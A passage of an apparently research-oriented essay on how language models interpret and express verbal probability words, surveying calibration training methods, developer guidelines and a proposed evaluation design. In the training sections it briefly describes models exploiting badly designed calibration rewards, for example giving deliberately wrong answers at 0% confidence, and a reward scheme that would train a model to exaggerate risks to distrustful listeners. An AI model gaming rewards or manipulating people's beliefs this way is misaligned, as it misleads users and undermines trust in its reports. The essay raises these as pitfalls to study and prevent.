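This is a good reason not to write "14.6%", but a weaker reason to leave the number out. People often take round numbers as approximations, so "about 15%" suggests that the estimate is rough, and "somewhere between 5% and 30%" shows how rough. "Unlikely" is vague too, but the reader can't tell from it whether the model's estimate is a well-measured 15% or a guess that could easily be 5% or 30%.

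The source of the number matters as well. "15 in 100 patients get this side effect" reports a frequency that someone has counted, while "I'd put the chance that you have it at about 15%" reports the model's opinion. The paper describes a similar distinction between saying that something is 60% certain and saying "I am 60% certain". People found the impersonal version more trustworthy and the personal one more agreeable and engaging. If a model puts its own guess in the impersonal form, it could easily lead people to trust that guess more than they should.

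For these reasons, when a model tells someone about a risk that could affect a decision, the best default is a probability word with a rough number or range. In casual conversation the word alone is usually enough, because a percentage on every remark would be tiresome and misreading "it might rain later" does little harm.

### Passing on someone else's forecast

A model that passes on a forecast has to interpret it and then reword it, and can make a mistake at either step. For example, a hospital letter might call an infection after surgery "unlikely", and the patient's daughter might ask a chatbot to explain it in simpler language. If the chatbot writes that an infection is "possible", that is true in a sense, but she may think the risk is twice as high as the letter suggested.

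The chatbot's safest course is to keep the original word and attribute it, as in "The hospital says an infection is 'unlikely'." If the hospital publishes a scale, the chatbot can add the scale's range for that word. If it doesn't, the chatbot can describe how people generally use the word. In Kucharski's quiz, for example, at least 80% of people put "unlikely" between 5% and 30%. The chatbot shouldn't turn the word into a single figure and present that as the hospital's estimate.

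The chatbot may also have its own estimate of the risk, for example that such infections follow 2% of these operations. That's worth telling the daughter, but in a separate statement. Otherwise she can't distinguish the hospital's confidence from the chatbot's, which was the problem with ChatGPT's headlines about climate change and vaccination.

Small shifts can build up when a forecast passes through several hands. Suppose each person in a chain raises the odds by a fifth because the flood is dangerous, and then passes on a phrase that conveys the new figure. After five people, the 15% has become

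$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 1.2^5\approx 0.44,\qquad\text{or about } 31\%$$

If each person also chooses a stronger phrase, which multiplies the odds by a further 1.2, the fifth listener's estimate is about 52%. These factors are invented, but such a chain is plausible now that a model may summarize an article that another model drafted from a report.

Compensation doesn't solve this, because a model can't tell how many others have already compensated. If three models in a row each weaken the wording by a factor of 1.2 in odds, and only the human at the end adjusts it back up by the same factor, the human will read the original 15% as 11%. Attaching a number to the original forecast stops the drift in both directions, provided that everyone in the chain passes it on.

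### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI advises that a model should generally communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. The guideline ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

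By default, models should express their uncertainty in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages or confidence intervals for it only if the user or developer explicitly asks. This guideline conflicts with the policy of adding a number. A model could probably still report that 15 in 100 patients get a side effect, because that is a fact about patients and not a measure of the model's confidence. But the guideline counts predictions as a type of uncertainty, so a model would by default use words for its own estimate of the chance of a flood next week.

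Under the guideline, a model should also express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. This is about the harm a wrong answer could do, not about using stronger words for severe events. The added doubt could still change how likely readers think an event is, in a direction that depends on how the model phrases its answer. If the model adds doubt to "this mole is harmless", the user will think cancer more likely, but if it adds doubt to "this mole is cancerous", the user will think cancer less likely.

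The document also prohibits models from misleading users, whether by stating falsehoods or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It prohibits even white lies, so a model may not soften a probability to spare someone's feelings. Models must also not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis, which counts against using strong words to frighten people into caution. The factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so an anxious patient and a calm one should get the same probability.

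The uncertainty guideline does not mention that people read the same word differently for common and rare events, or for mild and severe ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the document, in August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. The summary of that update does not mention probability words.

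In a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants its Claude models to be helpful and honest and to avoid deceptive actions. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists being calibrated, non-deceptive and non-manipulative among the qualities that the constitution includes under honesty.

These qualities rule out exaggerating a risk to push someone into action, but they don't settle whether a model should use a fixed scale or compensate for readers' shifts. Unlike a percentage, a word can be calibrated only once someone has attached a number to it, which could be the number on the model's scale or the one in the reader's head. In the river example, "unlikely" is calibrated by the scale, but readers take it to mean anything from 7% to 30%. The compensating model's "possible" and "very unlikely" are calibrated for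 those readers but would make no sense on any scale. Non-deception is a reason to attend to what readers will believe, and a model can do that by giving a number, without guessing how they interpret probability words.

A fixed scale is also a rule, and Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment. *Claude's new constitution* says that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. A rule for probability words seems to do little harm, because a model can use "unlikely" for the same range everywhere and still judge whether to give a number, how wide a range to state and what to advise.

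## How each choice could be trained and tested

Before training a model to read probability words, a developer has to decide which answer counts as correct. It could be the number people typically give, the number the speaker had in mind, or the range on an official scale.

### Three targets for reading

The typical human answer is the easiest to collect. Duan and colleagues averaged several older studies to build a table of the numbers people attach to each probability word. Where a study gave only a range, such as 55–85% for "likely", they took the midpoint. A model trained on such a table learns one number per word, regardless of the event.

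To learn the base-rate and severity effects, the model would need people's answers for the same word in many contexts. It would copy the shifts in how people read the word, including their mistakes, so this training suits only a model that has to predict how people will read a text. A single typical value also hides disagreement among readers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests predicting the whole spread of readings instead, which is harder.

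To train on intended probabilities, a developer needs speakers who record a number when they choose a word. A hospital could ask doctors to enter a percentage that patients don't see. If training minimizes the squared error between the model's answer and the recorded number, the best answer is the average probability that speakers have in mind when they use that word for that kind of event. The model then learns to adjust its reading of the word to the event only as much as speakers' usage justifies.

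The invented forecaster means, on average, a lower probability by "possible" when the event is rare. Suppose that human listeners count the base rate twice, and that an official scale puts "possible" at 30–50%.

| Training target | "Possible", common event | "Possible", rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human answer | 43% | 7% |
| Forecaster's intended probability | 45% | 25% |
| Fixed scale | 30–50% | 30–50% |

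The accurate gap between the two events is 20 points. A model trained on the human answers learns a gap of 36 points, and one trained on the scale may learn none. Neither the human answers nor the scale could reveal the mistake, because only the recorded probabilities show how large the shift should be. The records must also identify the event, or a model trained on them would learn 37% for both.

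Recording a number may change the word a doctor picks, so half the doctors should write the sentence before recording the number. Outcomes can't replace the recorded numbers, because a forecaster's estimates may be wrong. If events that a forecaster puts at 25% happen only 10% of the time, a model trained on outcomes will learn 10%, which is a better forecast but misstates what the forecaster thinks. Training on outcomes would also encourage the model to mix in its own beliefs, as the models Belem and colleagues tested already did. There seems to be no large collection of intended probabilities that covers both common and rare events and both mild and severe ones, so this method is untried.

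Training a model to follow a fixed scale takes the least data, just the scale and some documents that follow it. The penalty is zero for any answer inside the official range and grows outside it. This is the right target for an IPCC report, but the model also has to recognize which documents follow which scale, since "likely" in a text message has no official range. Because every answer inside the range scores equally well, the model doesn't learn that a rare event probably belongs near the bottom of the range.

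### Turning confidence into words

The simplest way to train a model to write probability words is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, made the examples from the model's own answers. They asked it each question ten times and measured its confidence in an answer by the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They then used a table to convert the confidence into a word. For example, if six of the other nine answers named the same film director, the confidence was 67% and the word was "likely". A second model rewrote the answer to include the word, and they trained the first model on the results.

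The score for how well the words matched the confidence runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relation. One model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 0.52 at first, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points on each of three sets of questions. A different list of words, with "reasonably possible" in place of "likely", worked just as well, so a model can probably learn whatever scale a developer chooses.

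These scores don't show that people would understand the words, because GPT-5 judged how confident each answer sounded, and its instructions included examples from the same table. The table also assigned "impossible" to any confidence up to 10%, and about a third of the trained model's answers to one set of obscure questions contained that word. A sentence like "It is impossible that she directed the film" rules her out, even though the model means to offer her name as its best guess.

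Because the table takes only the confidence as input, it gives the same word for every subject. A developer who wanted the model to mirror human speakers could use a separate table for each kind of event, based on the words speakers choose. A developer who wanted the model to compensate could base the tables on how listeners interpret those words. Nobody seems to have tried either. In the 53 publications that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* surveys, 61% of the methods expressed uncertainty in numbers, and only 19% worked words naturally into the answer.

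### Training with a listener

A table works only if the developer already knows how readers will understand each word. In 2024, two groups of researchers instead scored a model's text by what a listener concluded from it. They used reinforcement learning or a similar method, in which a model produces many texts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts. They began with Llama 2 7B, a small model, and had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one paragraph and attached a confidence to each claim according to how many of the originals contained it. After fine-tuning Llama 2 to write such paragraphs directly, they repeated the following steps:

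1. Choose a trivia question with a known answer and ask the model for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Have a second model, the simulated reader, list the answers that the paragraph supports and give each a probability.
3. Reward the writer with the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer.
4. Adjust the writer to make well-rewarded paragraphs more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version.

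If the reader puts 60% on the correct answer, the reward is $\ln 0.6\approx -0.5$. At 10% it is $-2.3$, and at 1% it is $-4.6$. A confident false claim therefore gets a much lower reward than an honest "I'm not sure". The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so the writer's average reward is highest when the reader's probabilities are the true ones.

Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated when they read the trained model's text than when they read text from models trained only for factual accuracy, and the forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions, medical questions and biographies. But many of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, as in "I estimate with 75% confidence". Band and colleagues left it to future work to check whether models and people understand ambiguous words the same way.

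*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler listener, which only accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model estimated how likely it was to accept each one. The researchers then ranked the answers to each question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. They trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

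In a test on 100 questions with only five human listeners, the number of wrong answers that people accepted fell from 32 to 17 after training, while the number of right answers they accepted went from 31 to 30. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and was more assertive when it was right, sometimes rudely. For example, it gave "Duh" as its reason for being 100% confident that Pearl Harbor was attacked in December.

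Whether a listener accepts or rejects an answer is too coarse a signal to teach a model about probability words. A listener might reject a claim after hearing either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", so both would get the same score. The reader's forecasts in Band and colleagues' method are better suited, because a forecast of 15% can be scored differently from one of 7%.

Neither experiment could have taught a model to allow for base rates. Band and colleagues told their readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew about the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told the simulated listener the same and blanked out the answer it was judging. This makes sense for measuring how confident a text sounds, but it removes the prior expectations that produce the base-rate effect.

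Some later methods train a model's stated confidence without a listener. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *ConfTuner* (2025) both use the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Used alone, this score would reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a reward for being correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit badly designed rewards of this kind on practical datasets. These methods can improve the number behind a word, but they don't teach the model how people will read the word.

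### How a scoring rule leads to compensation

If the score depends on the listener's forecast, a model can learn to compensate for the severity effect without anyone telling it to. Suppose that the true risk is 15%. An invented listener reads "unlikely" as 25% when the outcome is severe and 18% when it is mild, and reads "very unlikely" as 12% and 7%. If the true probability is $p$ and the listener's forecast is $r$, the expected squared error is

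$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term is 0.1275 here, whatever word the model uses, so only the distance between the forecast and the true risk matters.

| Outcome | Word | Listener's forecast | $(r-p)^2$ | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | "unlikely" | 25% | 0.0100 | 0.1375 |
| Severe | "very unlikely" | 12% | 0.0009 | 0.1284 |
| Mild | "unlikely" | 18% | 0.0009 | 0.1284 |
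| Mild | "very unlikely" | 7% | 0.0064 | 0.1339 |

Training will favor "very unlikely" for the severe outcome and "unlikely" for the mild one. The logarithmic reward leads to the same choices. No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction with probability words.

Learning this from real outcomes would be slow. For the severe outcome, the two words' errors differ by 0.009 on average, but the difference varies by about ten times as much from one forecast to the next, because the event either happens or doesn't. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 forecasts. A researcher who sets the probability in the prompt can avoid the problem by using $(r-p)^2$ directly as the error.

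The score should also depend on what the listener thinks the speaker means, not on what the listener believes about the event. Suppose a resident thinks the chance of a flood is 5% and gives the model's forecast only half the weight. To leave this resident believing 15%, the model would have to convey 25%:

$$0.5\times 25\%+0.5\times 5\%=15\%$$

Rewarding the model based on what the resident believes would therefore train it to exaggerate to people who distrust it. Basing the reward on what the resident understood it to say would avoid this problem, because the resident can correctly report that the model said 15% and still disagree.

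### When the simulated listener is wrong

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the listener has to be simulated, and the model can learn only the shifts in meaning that the simulation includes. Suppose a mild outcome and a severe one each have a 15% chance, and the simulated listener ignores severity. It always reads "unlikely" as 21.5% and "very unlikely" as 9.5%, the averages of real listeners' readings for the two outcomes. The model learns to use "very unlikely" for both because 9.5% is slightly closer to 15%. Real listeners then put the mild outcome at 7%, less than half the true risk. The error in the simulation is 5.5 points for both outcomes, but the real errors are 3 points for the severe one and 8 for the mild one.

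The best evidence that this matters comes from a different task, in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write hints such as "look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts". They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a simulator to predict those decisions. They then rewarded the hint-writing model more when the simulator predicted that people would decide correctly.

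In a later experiment with 693 people, those who saw the resulting hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The figure was only 55.1% when the researchers had trained the simulator on decisions by a language model posing as a person. The language model was a poor stand-in because it was much better at the task than the volunteers who had supplied the human decisions. It was right 76.4% of the time, and they were right 51.3% of the time.

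The same thing could easily happen with probability words, because a model playing a patient may not shift its interpretation of them the way patients do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found that their behavior differed greatly from real users'. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes simulated users as more predictable, cooperative and well organized than people.

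A better simulation would also include people who read the same word differently. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which scores science news by how much readers learn from it, sorts its human participants into five types and simulates readers of each type in the same proportions. The researchers then adjust the simulation until its answers, including "I don't know", are distributed like people's. A simulation for probability words could similarly include some patients who suspect a doctor is being tactful and some who don't. It would need data on how real people interpret these words for mild and severe outcomes, and nobody seems to have built one.

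### Keeping the word the same

To train a model to use constant words, a developer could write prompts in pairs. One pair could reuse the river with a 15% chance of flooding, which threatens a field in one prompt and homes in the other. The model would lose reward for describing the two chances in different words:

$$\text{reward}=S-\lambda D,\qquad D=\tfrac12\sum_w\left|P(w\mid\text{field})-P(w\mid\text{homes})\right|$$

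Here $S$ is the score for choosing the right words, $P(w\mid\text{field})$ is how often the model uses the word $w$ when only a field is at risk, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model says "unlikely" 80% of the time for the field and 30% of the time for the homes, and "possible" the rest of the time. Then $D=0.5$. If it used each word as often for the field as for the homes, $D$ would be 0.

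A model could avoid the penalty by calling everything "possible", so the prompts should also include chances such as 5% and 40%, and $S$ should reward the word that the developer's scale assigns to each. Other pairs should vary how often the river floods. Every prompt has to state the probability, because otherwise the model might reasonably judge one flood more likely than the other, and the penalty would train it not to report the difference.

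The penalty should apply only to the words that describe the chance, because advice to the two sets of residents should differ. This method is also untried. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* suggests that reinforcement learning could make models' wording more consistent, since researchers have already used it for numerical confidence.

Some options need no training. A developer can put a fixed scale in the model's instructions and tell it to use the scale regardless of how common or serious the event is. This may be enough for the strongest models, since GPT-5.4 already chose nearly the same words across contexts when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave it a list of terms. A more reliable method is to have the model produce only a number and let an ordinary program add the matching word, as in "unlikely (about 15%)". The same number then always gets the same word, though the number can still be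 wrong.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes a model's wording without retraining the model. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the estimate using the model's past accuracy, looks up phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and has another model rewrite the answer. The system's list of phrases records the average reading of each phrase and how much readings vary. The confidence expressed in the rewritten answers matched the model's accuracy up to 58% better than the confidence in the originals did.

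A developer could make this system compensate by keeping separate lists for mild and severe outcomes, which would also be new. People would have to supply the readings for these lists. The readings in Yeh and colleagues' list come from language models, and Petridis and colleagues found that models assign somewhat higher probabilities to most probability words than people do.

### Preference training can undo the work

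Most chatbots also go through preference training, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, this stage can undo earlier training on probability words.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored hedged statements lowest. They averaged −1.86, compared with 0.82 for statements with a phrase expressing certainty and 4.03 for plain statements. The human raters whose choices the researchers examined also chose hedged answers less often, but they did not favor expressions of certainty. Chatbots that had gone through preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while models that had not used more hedges.

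Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five and found that all preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers added this hedge only to the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and used the difference as a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity before the model computed its score, which reduced the bias in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models tended to score the plain version higher when they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the hedged version higher when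 they couldn't.

Some developers penalize hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and cuts the reward by about 10% for each word such as "possibly", "probably" or "maybe" beyond an allowance that grows with the length of the description. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from using vague descriptions to avoid errors, which is reasonable for images. But under the same penalty, a model that explains medical risks would lose reward for "possibly" even when it was the most accurate word.

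These studies mostly concern a model's doubt about its own answer. A model that is sure the risk of a flood is 15% expresses no such doubt when it says "A flood is unlikely", and reward models may score that sentence as they would a plain statement. Researchers could test this by stating the true chance in the prompt and giving a reward model pairs of flood warnings that differ only in the probability word. Until someone has done that, developers should retest a model's use of probability words after preference training.

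### A test for reading, writing and relaying

A good test would vary the base rate, the severity and the probability word independently. Researchers would vary severity by changing only the damage an event does, and vary the base rate by changing only how often it happens. Two base rates, three levels of severity and five words would give 30 versions of each event, so twenty events, from floods to side effects to machine failures, would give 600 prompts. Nobody has yet run a test like this on language models.

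People should answer the same questions, because the older human studies used different events and wordings. One group would read the forecasts and say what probability the speaker has in mind. They would also say how common and serious they think each event is, to check that the changes had the intended effect. A second group, the speakers, would receive evidence about each event, write a forecast in words and record the probability they meant.

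The researchers would need about 300 answers to each version, or 9,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a severity effect as small as the one for deafness and insomnia ($d=0.23$) between any two versions. If each reader answered questions about ten unrelated events, 900 readers would be enough. Asking a model the same question about one river a thousand times can't replace asking it about many events, since its answers about that river may not be typical.

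For reading, the researchers could describe the answers with a simple model:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=a_w+b\,C+s\,H$$

Here $r$ is the reading and $a_w$ is a number for each word. $C$ is 1 for a common event and 0 for a rare one, and $H$ is 1 for a severe outcome and 0 for a mild one. The middle level of severity would need its own term. A common event multiplies the odds by $e^b$ and a severe outcome multiplies them by $e^s$. The researchers would estimate $b$ and $s$ from the readers' answers, from the language model's answers, and from the probabilities that speakers meant. They should also let $b$ and $s$ differ between words, in case words for low probabilities shift less.

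Suppose that when a probability word describes a common event rather than a rare one, readers infer odds 4 times as high, but speakers mean odds only twice as high. A language model that raises the odds by a factor of 2 has learned the accurate shift, while one that uses a factor of 4 has copied the readers' mistake. The second model should fail a test of what speakers meant but pass a test of predicting what readers will think.

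To test writing, researchers would give the language model a probability and ask it to describe that probability in its own words. Using a stronger word for a severe outcome than for a milder one with the same probability would suggest that the model copies human speakers. A weaker word would suggest that it compensates for the effect of severity on readers, and the same word would suggest that it follows a fixed scale. The researchers should report how often the word changes and how far human readers' estimates are from the stated probability, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The round-trip test that Petridis and colleagues used can't replace human readers, because it shows only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

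To test relaying, the researchers would give the language model forecasts from the human speakers and ask it to summarize them. New readers would see either the original or the summary and say what the original speaker thought. If the original conveys 12% and the summary conveys 20%, the model has multiplied the odds by

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.12/0.88}\approx 1.8$$

If the factor is 1.8 for dangerous complications but close to 1 for harmless ones, the model is adding its own severity effect. Relaying needs a separate score because errors in reading and writing can cancel out or add up. A model that interprets "unlikely" as too high a probability and then chooses words that understate the probability could pass on the right one by luck, but would probably fail with a different kind of event.
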